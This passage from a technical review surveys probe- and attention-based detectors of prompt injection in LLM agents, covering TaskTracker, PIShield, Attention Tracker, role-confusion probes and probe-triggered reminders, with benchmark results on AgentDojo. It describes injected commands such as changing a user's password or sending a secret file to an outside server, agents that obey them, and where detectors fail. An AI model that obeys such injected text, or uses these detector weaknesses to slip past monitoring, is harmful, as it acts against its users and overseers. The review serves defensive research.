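The third case comes from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents work in simulated offices, bank accounts and travel services. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a notice from the landlord and follow its instructions precisely. The notice announces a higher rent and asks the tenant to adjust a standing order. Although this instruction comes from a third party in a tool result, the agent should carry it out because the user has authorised it. In one attacked version, the notice also contains a command to change the user's password. The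 agent is now exposed to an injection, and it should still adjust the standing order but ignore the password command. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) points out that most defences cannot represent this mixture because they treat every instruction in external text as a threat.

Detecting that an input contains an instruction is different from detecting that it contains one the user did not authorise. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalises this difference by classifying an input relative to a higher-priority instruction, which for a tool result is the user's request. The input may contain a misaligned instruction, which is meant to override the higher-priority task; an aligned instruction, which is consistent with that task; or no relevant instruction. In the paper's example of an aligned instruction, a grammar checker returns "use active voice for clarity" to a writing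 assistant.

No detector can tell from the external text alone whether the user has authorised the instructions in it. If one user asks an agent to do whatever an email says and another asks only for a summary of the same email, only the first user has authorised the email's instructions. A detector that reads only the email will give it the same score in both cases.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, define task drift as any deviation from the user's instructions caused by external data. They count it as a malfunction even if the instruction in the data is harmless, so nobody's intentions need to be judged. They compare this standard to a rule in computer security that a region of memory may hold data or executable code but never both. The standard handles the quoted attack because it depends only on whether the model treats the quotation as a command. Applied strictly,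 though, it would also forbid the landlord task, in which the user wants the agent to treat data as instructions.

### TaskTracker: comparing before and after

Research on internal detectors for prompt injection largely goes back to TaskTracker, the detector that Abdelnabi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built to catch task drift. It runs the model once on the user's request alone and once on the request followed by the external text. Each time it saves the activation of the last token at a chosen layer. If these are *h*₀ and *h*₁, a logistic regression classifies the difference *h*₁ − *h*₀, with the score

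*s* = *w* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀) + *b* = *w* · *h*₁ − *w* · *h*₀ + *b*

In effect, the probe scores the context before and after the external text arrives and subtracts the first score from the second. The subtraction matters because the user's request is also an instruction, so it affects the score too. Suppose a complicated request gives *w* · *h*₀ = 5, rising to 5.3 after a clean document and to 9 after a poisoned one. A simple request gives 1, rising to 1.3 and 5. No threshold on the second score alone works, because the clean document with the complicated request (5.3) scores higher than the poisoned one with the simple request (5). The differences are 0.3 for both clean documents and 4 for both poisoned ones.

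Abdelnabi and colleagues wrapped each input in a template that asked the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. They read the activation at the point where the list would have started, without having the model write it. The template may be unnecessary, since single-layer probes on one model did equally well without it.

The training examples paired short Wikipedia passages with a user's task, usually a question about the passage. The poisoned examples also had a second task, such as a trivia question, inserted at the start, middle or end of the passage. None of the inserted tasks came from a collection of attacks. The test set, by contrast, had passages with several paragraphs, users who asked for two things at once, and injected tasks that included programming exercises, harmful questions and jailbreaks.

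On this test, the best single-layer probe for each of six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters had an AUROC between 0.994 and 0.999. At the lowest layer tested, where activations contain little context, the AUROC was only 0.62 to 0.83. The probes did not need all the training data, since one trained on 5% of the examples, about 40,000, still had an AUROC of 0.9986.

A probe could score well merely by detecting a sudden change of topic. To test this, Abdelnabi and colleagues injected a second question about the same passage, and the AUROC for Phi-3 3.8B, a small Microsoft model, still reached 0.999. They then made the clean passages harder to tell from the injected ones by having GPT-4 work the same questions into them as natural prose, such as "you may be wondering" followed by the question and its answer. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.58 at the two lowest layers tested, but was between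 0.989 and 0.997 at the three higher layers. The higher layers evidently distinguish a question put to the model from one that merely appears in the text. However, all the injections in this test had the same lead-in, so it covers only one way of phrasing them.

Quoted instructions were more difficult. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations, which are full of instructions to a chatbot but here served only as material. For this they used a second version of TaskTracker, a small network that measures how far the external text moves the model from the user's request. The average distance was 0.55 for ordinary clean passages and 1.57 for poisoned ones. For the conversations, it depended on the prompt:

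| What the prompt told the model about the conversation | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Only that it was a conversation | 1.15 |
| Where it began and ended, and not to follow further instructions | 1.03 |
| The same, with much more emphasis on ignoring instructions | 0.54 |

So the score depends on both the text and how the developer has told the model to treat it. This is useful for an application that handles quotations, but changing the system prompt can also change the rate of false alarms. Abdelnabi and colleagues take the result as a sign that TaskTracker responds to instructions the model is likely to attend to. The score does not predict whether the model will obey them, though, because the distances were about the same whether or not the model carried out the injected task.

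They also tested the probe on a private set of about 13,000 examples, which included documents of more than 10,000 tokens, several languages, code, and subtler injections. The AUROC was 0.934 without retraining and 0.989 after retraining on similar data. The first figure is a more realistic estimate of how a probe performs on unfamiliar material.

### Reading the external text alone

TaskTracker needs the user's request as a reference point. Two later detectors check the external text for any instruction, without using the request. This approach is simpler and lets an operator screen documents before any user asks about them.

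*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes InstructDetector, which combines two kinds of information from the 14th of 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The first is the activation of the last token, a vector of 4,096 numbers. The second is a gradient, which measures how a small change to each attention parameter in that layer would affect the loss for the reply "Sure" when it is paired with the external text. Calculating the gradient does not change the model's parameters. "Sure" is a more natural reply to a command than to an encyclopedia article, so the two kinds of text should produce different gradients.

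The gradient is very large, so Wen and colleagues shrink it to 400,000 numbers and then to the same size as the activation. They join the two vectors and pass the result to a small neural network, which they trained on only 200 texts, half of them plain Wikipedia articles and half articles with an instruction inserted. The detector correctly classified 99.60% of 2,000 new texts of the same kind. On news articles with instructions from a different collection, its accuracy was 96.90%.

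The activation or the gradient alone performs almost as well as the two combined. On the news articles, the activation alone gave 96.20% and the gradient alone 96.25%, so the combination got about 14 more texts right out of 2,000 than the activation did. The combination also needs a backward pass through the model as well as the usual forward pass. Wen and colleagues suggest using the method to filter documents in advance, where the delay matters less.

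Removing every text that the detector flagged reduced the success rate of attacks against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 33.57% to 0.12% on BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections. This shows high recall, but not whether the detector is selective, because a detector that flagged everything would bring the rate to zero.

In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used only the activation. They gave the external text to the model as if it were a user's message, took the residual stream at the last token, and applied logistic regression. They trained a probe on every layer and kept the layer whose probe classified held-out examples most accurately. Their 20,000 training texts, half with an inserted instruction, included Wikipedia extracts of up to 10,000 words.

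At its default threshold, PIShield flagged an average of 0.5% of harmless texts across six datasets and missed an average of 1.4% of attacks across eight. If 1 text in 1,000 contained an injection, about 16% of flagged texts would be real attacks at these rates. That is much better than the hypothetical detector with a 1% false-positive rate, but still too low to justify blocking every flagged text without a second check.

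The long training texts probably helped. Zou and colleagues also tested TaskTracker on two sets of long, harmless documents. It flagged 86% and 71% of them, while PIShield flagged 2% and 0%. Almost perfect results on short passages had not revealed TaskTracker's high false-positive rate on long ones.

They found that PIShield worked across a wide range of thresholds, but this may not hold for other models. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, built another last-token detector and tested it on jailbreaks together with injections from PIShield's data. When they applied their settings to a new model, the detector's F1 score on text (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.62. Changing only the threshold for that model raised it to 0.79.

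InstructDetector and PIShield both work much worse on a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. With the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, InstructDetector's accuracy fell to 69–74%, and Zou and colleagues found no layer that worked well for PIShield. This suggests that the probes use something the model learns during instruction training.

Neither evaluation included many harmless instructions. The negative examples in Wen and colleagues' tests were plain articles, so the detector only had to distinguish articles that contained a command from articles that didn't. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may raise false alarms when a text legitimately contains instructions. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of defining prompt injection.

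### Testing instructions that the user authorised

Jia and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this problem. They used GPT-4o to create material for 80 agents in eight areas, including coding, shopping and messaging. For indirect injection, each agent had about 200 tool results with a misaligned instruction, 100 with an aligned one and 100 with none. In each area, they trained detectors on eight agents and tested them on the other two.

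When retrained on this data, with misaligned instructions labelled as attacks and everything else as harmless, TaskTracker's method still flagged about 20% of harmless tool results and missed about 24% of attacks, averaged over the eight areas. The false-positive rate ranged from 1% in teaching to 37% in entertainment. Since the retrained detector was trained with correct labels, these errors can't simply come from a training set that treated every instruction as an attack. A linear probe on the activation difference seems to have trouble distinguishing instructions that fit the user's request from those that don't.

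AlignSentinel, their own detector, directly measures how the tool result relates to the user's request. For each token in the tool result, it records how much weight each attention head gives to each token in the request. The simpler version averages these weights for each head and passes the averages to a small neural network, which chooses among the three categories. Tokens in a misaligned instruction tend to attend less to the user's request.

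In every area, AlignSentinel flagged at most 1% of harmless tool results and missed at most 1% of attacks. When Jia and colleagues trained it on four areas and tested it on the other four, using Qwen3-8B, neither rate exceeded 4%. These results are very good, but the test may be easy because its misaligned instructions are designed to pull the model away from the user's task. An injection that changed the payee in the landlord's notice would be much closer to what the user had asked for.

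### Exposure in eight agents

The detectors so far mostly judge one text at a time, but an agent's context also contains the system message, the user's request, earlier tool calls and their results. In August 2026, Dong and colleagues published the largest study of whether a probe can find an injection in such a context.

Dong and colleagues used eight open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-2B (2 billion parameters) to Kimi-K3 (2.8 trillion). The agents worked through AgentDojo's tasks in four suites: banking, Slack, travel and office work. The researchers combined each suite with four versions of the system message and six phrasings of the injection. One phrasing does not apply to the office suite, which leaves 92 of the 96 possible combinations.

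The researchers planned 61,608 runs for each of seven models, which produced between about 200,000 and 334,000 labelled points per model. The agent had been exposed to an injection at 13% to 23% of those points. For Kimi-K3, they had only enough computing power to run part of the design. Even in an attacked run, the injection appears only if the agent opens the file or message that contains it, so attacked runs also supply many of the harmless examples.

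The probes are linear and read the residual stream at a single token near the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so they can give a score before the model generates anything. Dong and colleagues trained on the 8 combinations of two suites, two phrasings and two system messages. They tested on the 16 combinations in which the suite, phrasing and system message were all new. For instance, a probe trained only on Slack and office tasks was tested on banking and travel tasks.

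The best layer in each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on this test. Random directions in the same activations averaged 0.46 to 0.59, which is close to chance. Model size made little difference. The smallest model reached 0.979 and Kimi-K3 reached 0.977, although an appendix gives 0.960 for Kimi-K3.

There are two reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. The first is that Dong and colleagues picked the layer with the highest AUROC on the test set itself, which they say was meant to describe where the signal is strongest. An operator would have to choose a layer using other data and might do worse. The best layer varied from the 2nd of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to the 92nd of 93 in Kimi-K3. For Qwen3-8B the choice hardly matters, since AUROC averaged about 0.94 to 0.95 across layers, depending on the exact token. For Qwen3.5-9B the average was only 0.72 to 0.84, against 0.93 to 0.94 for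 the best layer, even though the probes fitted their training data almost perfectly.

The attacks in the test were also only partly new, because two of the four new phrasings share nearly all their wording with a longer message in the training set. However, the probe still detected injections after they were reworded. When another language model rewrote them until they succeeded against the agent, the best-layer AUROC was 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Google's Gemma-4-31B. The rewriting targeted only the agent, so these results provide little evidence about an attacker who targets both the agent and the probe.

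Dong and colleagues ran several other tests with Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 8 combinations | New suites, phrasings and system messages | 0.976 |
| 256 examples | The same | 0.909 |
| AgentDojo | Two other agent benchmarks | 0.965 |
| English AgentDojo | Chinese translation | 0.940 |
| Chinese translation | English AgentDojo | 0.953 |

The results across languages show that the probe doesn't depend on particular English words. But the translation kept the structure of the tasks and attacks, so anything the probe had learned about that structure would also carry over. Probes built from small neural networks transferred less well than linear probes, as did probes that read three neighbouring layers together.

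The timing of the check mattered more. In both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the signal was strongest just before the agent began its turn. After the agent had finished reasoning, the best AUROCs were 0.935 for Qwen3-8B and 0.837 for Qwen3.5-9B, and they fell to 0.794 and 0.712 once it had written a tool call. This kind of probe therefore works best when a check is also most useful, before the agent has done anything.

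Base models did well in this study, unlike in the two earlier ones, with best-layer AUROCs of 0.964 for Qwen3-8B and 0.945 for Qwen3.5-9B. This study used a different model family and a different task, in which the probe reads a whole agent conversation rather than one isolated text. A base model may represent the wording or setting of an attack without treating the attack as a command.

Dong and colleagues also ran the text of other agents' conversations through Qwen3-8B and applied its probe without retraining. The probe did about as well as those trained on the agents' own activations. This works because exposure depends on what the agent has read, so a probe on another model can detect it from the same text. The method makes it possible to monitor a closed model whose activations are unavailable, though it requires running a second model over the text. The monitor then works like a black-box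 filter, because it has no information about what happens inside the agent.

High scores on AgentDojo also don't establish that a probe has found the injection itself, since Kale and Vishwanath later found that seven statistics about the conversation's position and length can score nearly as well in this kind of test. Even a perfect exposure probe would not let an operator predict what the agent will do next. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, agents often followed injections that the probe had correctly flagged.

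## Detecting that the model is following an injected instruction

An exposure probe can correctly flag an injection that the agent would have ignored. To predict whether the agent will follow an injection, a detector has to measure how the model handles the injected text.

### Four events

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an email, and the email contains a command to forward an invoice to a stranger. Four different things may happen:

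1. The injection is present, because the command is in the text that the model reads.
2. The model registers the injection, meaning that its activations mark the command as an attack.
3. The command gains influence over the response, for example by making the model more likely to forward the invoice.
4. The model complies and forwards the invoice.

A prompt can contain an injection that the model doesn't register as an attack. Gupta and Tembey looked for signs that Google's Gemma-4-26B had registered one, using the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model may be about to use. They searched for concepts such as "injection" and "fraud". The resulting score barely distinguished injections that Gemma went on to obey from harmless prompts (AUROC 0.519, where 0.5 is chance). As far as this method could show, Gemma mostly hadn't registered the injections it obeyed.

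Another injection in the same study instructed Gemma to act as an audit tool and list every user's password. Gemma's summary described the injection as a jailbreak technique and listed no passwords. The model had processed the command, but it had no other visible effect on the summary.

Injected commands also often influence a model without making it comply. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B texts to classify by sentiment, some with injected commands. The injections drew attention away from the developer's instruction so reliably that a probe on attention separated injected texts from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000. But with one basic instruction template, 322 of the 500 attacks failed.

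The order isn't strict either. Gemma obeyed many injections, apparently without registering them, and a model can also register an injection and then obey it.

### Attention Tracker

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that some attention heads at the last token before the model's answer attend strongly to the original instruction when the input is clean, but shift towards the injected command during an attack. They call this the distraction effect.

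To find these heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences. They gave the model an instruction to say a certain word, followed by one of the sentences, either clean or with a simple injected command at the end. For each head, they measured how much attention the last token paid to the instruction, and calculated the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* for each group. They kept a head only if

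*μ*(clean) − 4*σ*(clean) > *μ*(attacked) + 4*σ*(attacked)

Suppose one head's attention to the instruction averages 0.60 on clean inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and 0.20 on attacked inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Four standard deviations below the clean average is 0.44, and four above the attacked average is 0.32. The head qualifies because the first number is higher. Another head averages 0.50 on clean inputs and 0.30 on attacked inputs, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.05. Its attention also drops, but the same calculation gives 0.18 and 0.50, so it doesn't qualify.

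In Llama 3 8B, this strict rule kept about 0.3% of the attention heads. Using only those heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 on one benchmark, compared with 0.821 using all heads.

The detector then averages the selected heads' attention to the instruction into a focus score, and raises an alarm if the score is too low. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the published code uses a ratio instead of the plain sum described in the original paper. If a head pays attention *I* to the instruction and *D* to the external data, its focus is *I* / (*I* + *D*). Attention to formatting tokens drops out of this ratio. For two selected heads, the calculation might look like this:

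| Input | Head | Attention to instruction | Attention to data | Focus | Average focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean email | A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | |
| | B | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| Email with injection | A | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.20 | |
| | B | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag only the second email. The arithmetic takes almost no compute, but the detector can use a lot of memory because it needs the attention weights, which standard optimised software doesn't keep. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, keeping them for a 2,048-token prompt raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, although a better implementation could store only the last token's weights.

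Hung and colleagues tested five models on two benchmarks and got AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00. They also found that attack styles that succeeded more often left less attention on the original instruction. This suggests that the score tracks how much the injected instruction influences the model, but the comparison is between whole categories of attack and doesn't show that the score can predict whether a single attack will succeed.

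The method did much worse on agents. Kawasaki and Lee tested it on 51 examples from AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, with heads selected using the same kind of synthetic sentences, and the average AUROC over five models was 0.57. AgentDojo's tool outputs are much longer than the texts in the original tests, and the focus scores of clean and poisoned outputs largely overlapped.

Selecting the heads on AgentDojo itself raised the average only to 0.62. The selection rule relies on attention to the user's instruction falling during an attack, but in Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the heads attended more to the instruction when a tool output contained an injection. Kawasaki and Lee therefore weighted each head by the difference between its average focus on attacked inputs and on clean inputs, divided by the sum of the two variances. The weight is positive if the head's focus rises under attack and negative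 if it falls.

This version reached 0.94 on held-out AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on other datasets. These figures are rough because there were so few examples. Still, an operator can't assume that heads chosen on short synthetic sentences will work for an agent.

Attention can also predict compliance directly. Qin and colleagues trained two sparse linear probes on the same ratios from every head, one to predict whether an injection is present and the other to predict whether the model will follow it. They trained the second probe only on attacked inputs. For Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about 10 heads per task and the compliance probe typically used 100 to 300. The two sets of weights were nearly orthogonal, so a high score on one probe implies little about the score on the other.

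Gupta and Tembey report that the presence score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.707, compared with an average of 0.953 for the compliance probe. The tests used ordinary text tasks such as translation and summarising, which have simpler prompts than an agent's.

### Role confusion

A chat model's input has tags that mark the role of each piece of text, such as system message, user message or tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that injections work because models infer the role mainly from how the text is written and only weakly from its tag.

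To measure this, Ye and colleagues needed probes that had learned the effect of the tags alone. In ordinary conversations, text with a user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe could learn either property. They therefore took passages of web text and made five versions of each, tagged as system, user, tool, the model's reasoning, or the model's answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict the tag from each token's activation. Since the words were the same in all five versions, only the tags could explain any difference in the activations.

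The probe gives each token a probability for every role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the tool role "Toolness". They took messages from 200 real conversations and changed their tags from user to tool. In four open-weight models, the average Userness of these messages was still between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never exceeded 20%.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether Userness predicts successful attacks. They wrote 212 templates that all contained the same command to send a secret file to an outside server, but presented the command's source in different ways. An agent had to summarise a web page containing one of these templates. They averaged Userness over the command's tokens only and grouped 1,000 attempts into bands by this average. In the lowest band, 2% of attacks succeeded. The success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, reaching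 70% in the highest band.

The command never changed, so its meaning can't explain this rise, but some templates may have been more persuasive for reasons unrelated to roles. Ye and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing templates that claimed the same source, and found that Userness still predicted success. In a related experiment, attackers imitated the model's own reasoning. When the researchers reworded this text to make the same argument in a different style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is better evidence that style has a causal effect, although rewording can also change how convincing an argument is.

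*RAP-ID* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines measures of several of the four events into one score. Yang and colleagues assume that an attack has to imitate a system instruction, take attention away from the real one, and activate concepts associated with risk. They measure all three during the model's first pass over the input, without training a classifier. Imitation is close to role confusion, and the shift in attention is close to what Attention Tracker measures. Activation of risk concepts is closer to a sign that the model has registered the attack. Yang and colleagues report significant overall improvements over heuristic methods, on jailbreaks as well as attacks on agents. But the combined score can be high for different reasons, so it can't show by itself whether a model is about to comply.

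### Testing the effect of changing activations

A probe can show that activations contain information about a command's role, but not that the model uses this information. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model uses it by changing activations and observing what the model did next.

Yu and colleagues first trained probes to tell whether a sentence was an instruction or data. For example, "Calculate 24 plus 76" is an instruction after "Execute this request" and data after "Summarize this note". Some versions had quotation marks, and in the hardest test the relationship between quotation marks and role was the reverse of what it had been in training. The probes still had AUROCs of 0.924 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier that used only the length, position and punctuation of the text scored 0.508. But it didn't use words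 such as "execute" and "summarize", so a simple text filter might also have done well.

This result doesn't contradict role confusion, because the two studies read different tokens. Ye and colleagues read the tokens of the injected command, while Yu and colleagues read the last token before the model acts, where the activation can reflect what the user asked the model to do with the sentence.

For the causal test, they used 100 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt required a weather tool and the other a calculator. They ran the model on both and copied part of the last token's activation from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. The part they copied lay along the role direction, which runs from the average activation for data to the average for instructions. If *h* is the original activation, *h*′ the activation from the other run, and *d* the role direction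 with length 1, the patched activation is

*h* + (*d* · (*h*′ − *h*))*d*

The patch changes only the component along the role direction *d*. At layers 8 to 16 of Qwen2.5-7B, it never changed which tool the model chose, although probes could already detect the role. It changed the choice in 82% of cases at layer 18 and 98% at layer 22. Copying everything except the role direction changed only 4% to 7% of choices at layers 18 to 22. Probes can therefore detect a signal several layers before changing it has much effect.

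This is weaker evidence about roles than it may seem, because both prompts in each pair were direct requests from the user and so had the same role. If the direction represented only role, copying it should have made little difference, so it probably also carries information about which tool the user wants. Yu and colleagues say that the test shows sensitivity to changes along this direction, not how the model normally makes its decision.

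They also tried to stop attacks on agents in AgentDojo using a different direction, the average difference in activations between agents that had followed an injection and agents that had resisted. Reducing the activation along this direction just before Qwen acted lowered attack success from 84.4% to 31.3% in 96 runs. The same change at a random token left it at 83.3%. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the original role direction left attack success near its starting value of 34.6%, while a direction learned from Slack runs reduced it to 21.2%.

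These directions didn't transfer well. One direction, learned from synthetic tool outputs, cut the success rate of similar attacks from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had little effect in Slack or when the injection came from the agent's stored memory. On Llama, a fixed direction also failed against attackers who adapted.

### Five methods on the same attacks

Studies of internal detectors usually differ in their models, attacks and definitions of success, so their scores are hard to compare. Gupta and Tembey tested five methods on the same prompts, using two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. The methods were PIShield's last-token probe for injection presence, the exposure probe, Attention Tracker, a role probe, and a classifier based on the Jacobian lens.

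Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. Another language model judged each response to an attack twice, and cases with disagreement or low confidence went to a further judgment. An attack counted as successful only if the response materially followed the injected instruction, so quoting or warning about the instruction didn't count. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma. Gupta and Tembey then calculated one AUROC for successful attacks and another for unsuccessful ones, each against the same harmless prompts:

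| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On both models, Attention Tracker was best at separating successful attacks from harmless prompts, and PIShield was best at separating unsuccessful ones. Overall AUROC doesn't show this difference because it pools both kinds of attack. On Gemma, PIShield scored 0.935 overall and Attention Tracker only 0.707, mainly because 72% of the attacks had failed. An operator who chose PIShield based on these scores would have the weaker of the two detectors for successful attacks.

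Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise, and so easy to detect and reject, while a subtler one may be harder to recognise but have more influence. This would explain the results for PIShield and Attention Tracker, but it fits those for the exposure probe less well. Like PIShield, the exposure probe reads the end of the prompt and was trained on labels for whether an injection was present, not whether the model obeyed it. Yet it did better on successful attacks. The two probes had different training data, which may matter as much as the event each is meant to detect.

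The comparison also required substantial changes to the methods. PIShield normally processes only the external text, but here it was given the complete prompt. The role probe measured how much the injected text resembled a system message, whereas Ye and colleagues had compared it to a user message. The exposure probe was trained on AgentDojo conversations but tested on single prompts. The Jacobian lens classifier used some activations from the response, so it could not have stopped the response before it began. Low scores may therefore reflect these changes rather than the original methods.

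All prompts used the same template, with clearly labelled sections for the task and the external content. This probably helped Attention Tracker, which had scored only 0.57 on AgentDojo's longer and messier inputs.

Another problem is that Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions, all made by the same recipe, to get more successful ones. These account for 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen but 234 of the 569 on Gemma, so a detector's score for successful attacks on Gemma depends partly on how it responds to that recipe. The Qwen results are less affected, and they show the same division between methods.

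### The knowledge–action gap

Agents sometimes obey injections that an exposure probe has flagged, which Dong and colleagues call the knowledge–action gap. To see where the process fails, they examined Qwen3-8B's written reasoning at 634 points where the agent had just read an injection that the probe flagged.

Gupta and Tembey quote results showing that in 47.0% of these cases (about 298), the agent explicitly recognised the risk but its next action wasn't defensive. In another 30.9% (about 196), its reasoning didn't mention the risk. An agent that doesn't act defensively isn't necessarily obeying the injection, because it may be carrying on with the user's task. Qwen3-8B achieved the attacker's goal in 24.1% of all Dong and colleagues' runs with an injection.

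When the reasoning was effectively defensive, the attack failed 92.9% of the time, compared with about 76% for all attacks on this model. Defensive reasoning is therefore a useful sign of safety, but a weaker one than it would seem from the 92.9% alone.

Exposure probes also worked on base models, so Dong and colleagues hypothesise that base models already contain the information and that later training fails to connect it to the model's actions. But if a base model represents only the wording of an attack, it has no concept of a threat that later training could connect to those actions.

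The proposed remedy uses the probe to trigger a reminder. Before each of the agent's turns, the probe computes an exposure score. If the score is above 0.5, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injected instructions, and the model continues from there. The reminder stays active for the next three turns.

Dong and colleagues tested this on six models with the eight most difficult combinations of task suite, attack and system message from banking and travel. They ran 3,408 attack trials for each model and method, as well as 291 ordinary tasks without attacks. The table gives attack success first and the share of ordinary tasks completed second:

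| Model | No defence | Text reminder after every tool result | Reasoning reminder on every turn | Reasoning reminder triggered by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% / 50.7% | 8.5% / 47.9% | 2.3% / 29.2% | 3.2% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
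| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% / 91.4% | 0.0% / 93.5% | 0.0% / 91.1% | 0.0% / 91.8% |

The triggered reminder cut attack success from 47.2% with no defence to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B, and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. Most of this reduction comes from the reminder rather than the probe, since using the reminder on every turn protected the agents about equally well. Using the probe to trigger the reminder leaves ordinary work mostly undisturbed. On Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 69.1% of ordinary tasks with the triggered reminder and 54.3% with the constant one.

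A much simpler defence, adding a text reminder to every tool result, did about as well for two of the models. It left attack success at 0.1% on Qwen3.5-27B and 0% on Gemma, with similar results on ordinary tasks. With only 291 ordinary runs, differences of two or three percentage points could easily be chance. Each probe read the layer that had done best on banking and travel, so the triggered version may do slightly worse on completely new tasks. Dong and colleagues did not test attackers who targeted the reminder.

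These results show that the models can resist many injections when reminded of the risk. But the constant reminder works without any probe, so the results don't show that reminders work by connecting the probe's signal to the model's decision.

### Choosing which event to detect

The best event to detect depends on what the operator does after an alarm. Qin and colleagues argue against rejecting an input merely because it contains an injection, since the user then loses a task that the model might have completed correctly. Their system, BASIS, rejects an input only if one probe detects an injection and the other predicts that the model will follow it. They tested it with six instruction templates, numbered 0 to 5, and 500 attacks on each. The counts of missed attacks below follow from their published rates for Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification:

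| Template | Attacks that would succeed | Successful attacks that BASIS missed | Resisted attacks that BASIS rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 178 | 8 (4%) | 12.4% |
| 1 | 265 | 19 (7%) | 8.9% |
| 2 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 9.2% |
| 3 | 50 | 6 (12%) | 6.2% |
| 4 | 0 | none to miss | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0 | none to miss | 0.0% |

The presence probe alone rejected every attack, including those the model would have resisted. BASIS rejected far fewer of the attacks the model would have resisted, but it also let through some that would succeed. Qin and colleagues report these misses as a share of all attacks, which never exceeds 3.8%. As a share of the attacks that would succeed, the misses reach 21% for template 2. That miss rate may be acceptable for a program that sorts product reviews, but not for an agent that makes payments.

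Compliance is also harder to predict than presence. Gupta and Tembey note that on Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues' probes for predicting attack success had AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891, while their exposure probes had 0.959 to 0.976. Part of this difference may be unavoidable because agents usually generate text with some randomness, so the same activations before a turn can lead to compliance in one run and resistance in another. A compliance detector also depends on the particular model. If the developer retrains the model to resist more attacks, the old compliance labels become wrong, but the presence labels remain correct.

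It is therefore better to detect the presence of an injection when the response to an alarm is mild. A reminder does little harm if the model would have resisted anyway, and removing the suspicious passage may still let the agent finish its task. A record of resisted injections also helps the operator identify hostile senders and websites. When the response is drastic, such as ending the task, estimating influence or compliance can prevent many unnecessary interruptions. Before an irreversible action such as a payment, the operator can also compare the proposed tool call with the user's request, because the agent has decided what to do but the software has not yet carried it out.

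## Detecting hazardous requests and harmful assistance

Hazardous requests are hard to detect because people with good reasons ask about the same subjects in much the same words. A security engineer and a criminal may both want to know how a piece of malware spreads.

### Topic, intent, knowledge and assistance

A detector of "dangerous-knowledge use" might track any of four things:

- The text is about a sensitive topic, such as viruses or malware.
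- The request has harmful intent, meaning that it asks for something that would materially help an attack. This concerns what the user asks for, since nobody can read a private motive from the text.
- Hazardous knowledge is active inside the model, which is drawing on facts or skills that an attacker would need.
- The answer, or what an agent does, gives harmful assistance.

They often come apart:

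| Case | Sensitive topic | Harmful intent | Hazardous knowledge active | Harmful assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks how a famous data breach happened, and the model explains | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |
| A vaccine researcher asks which parts of a flu virus antibodies recognise, and the model explains | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |
| A user asks how to make a weapon, and the model refuses | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No |
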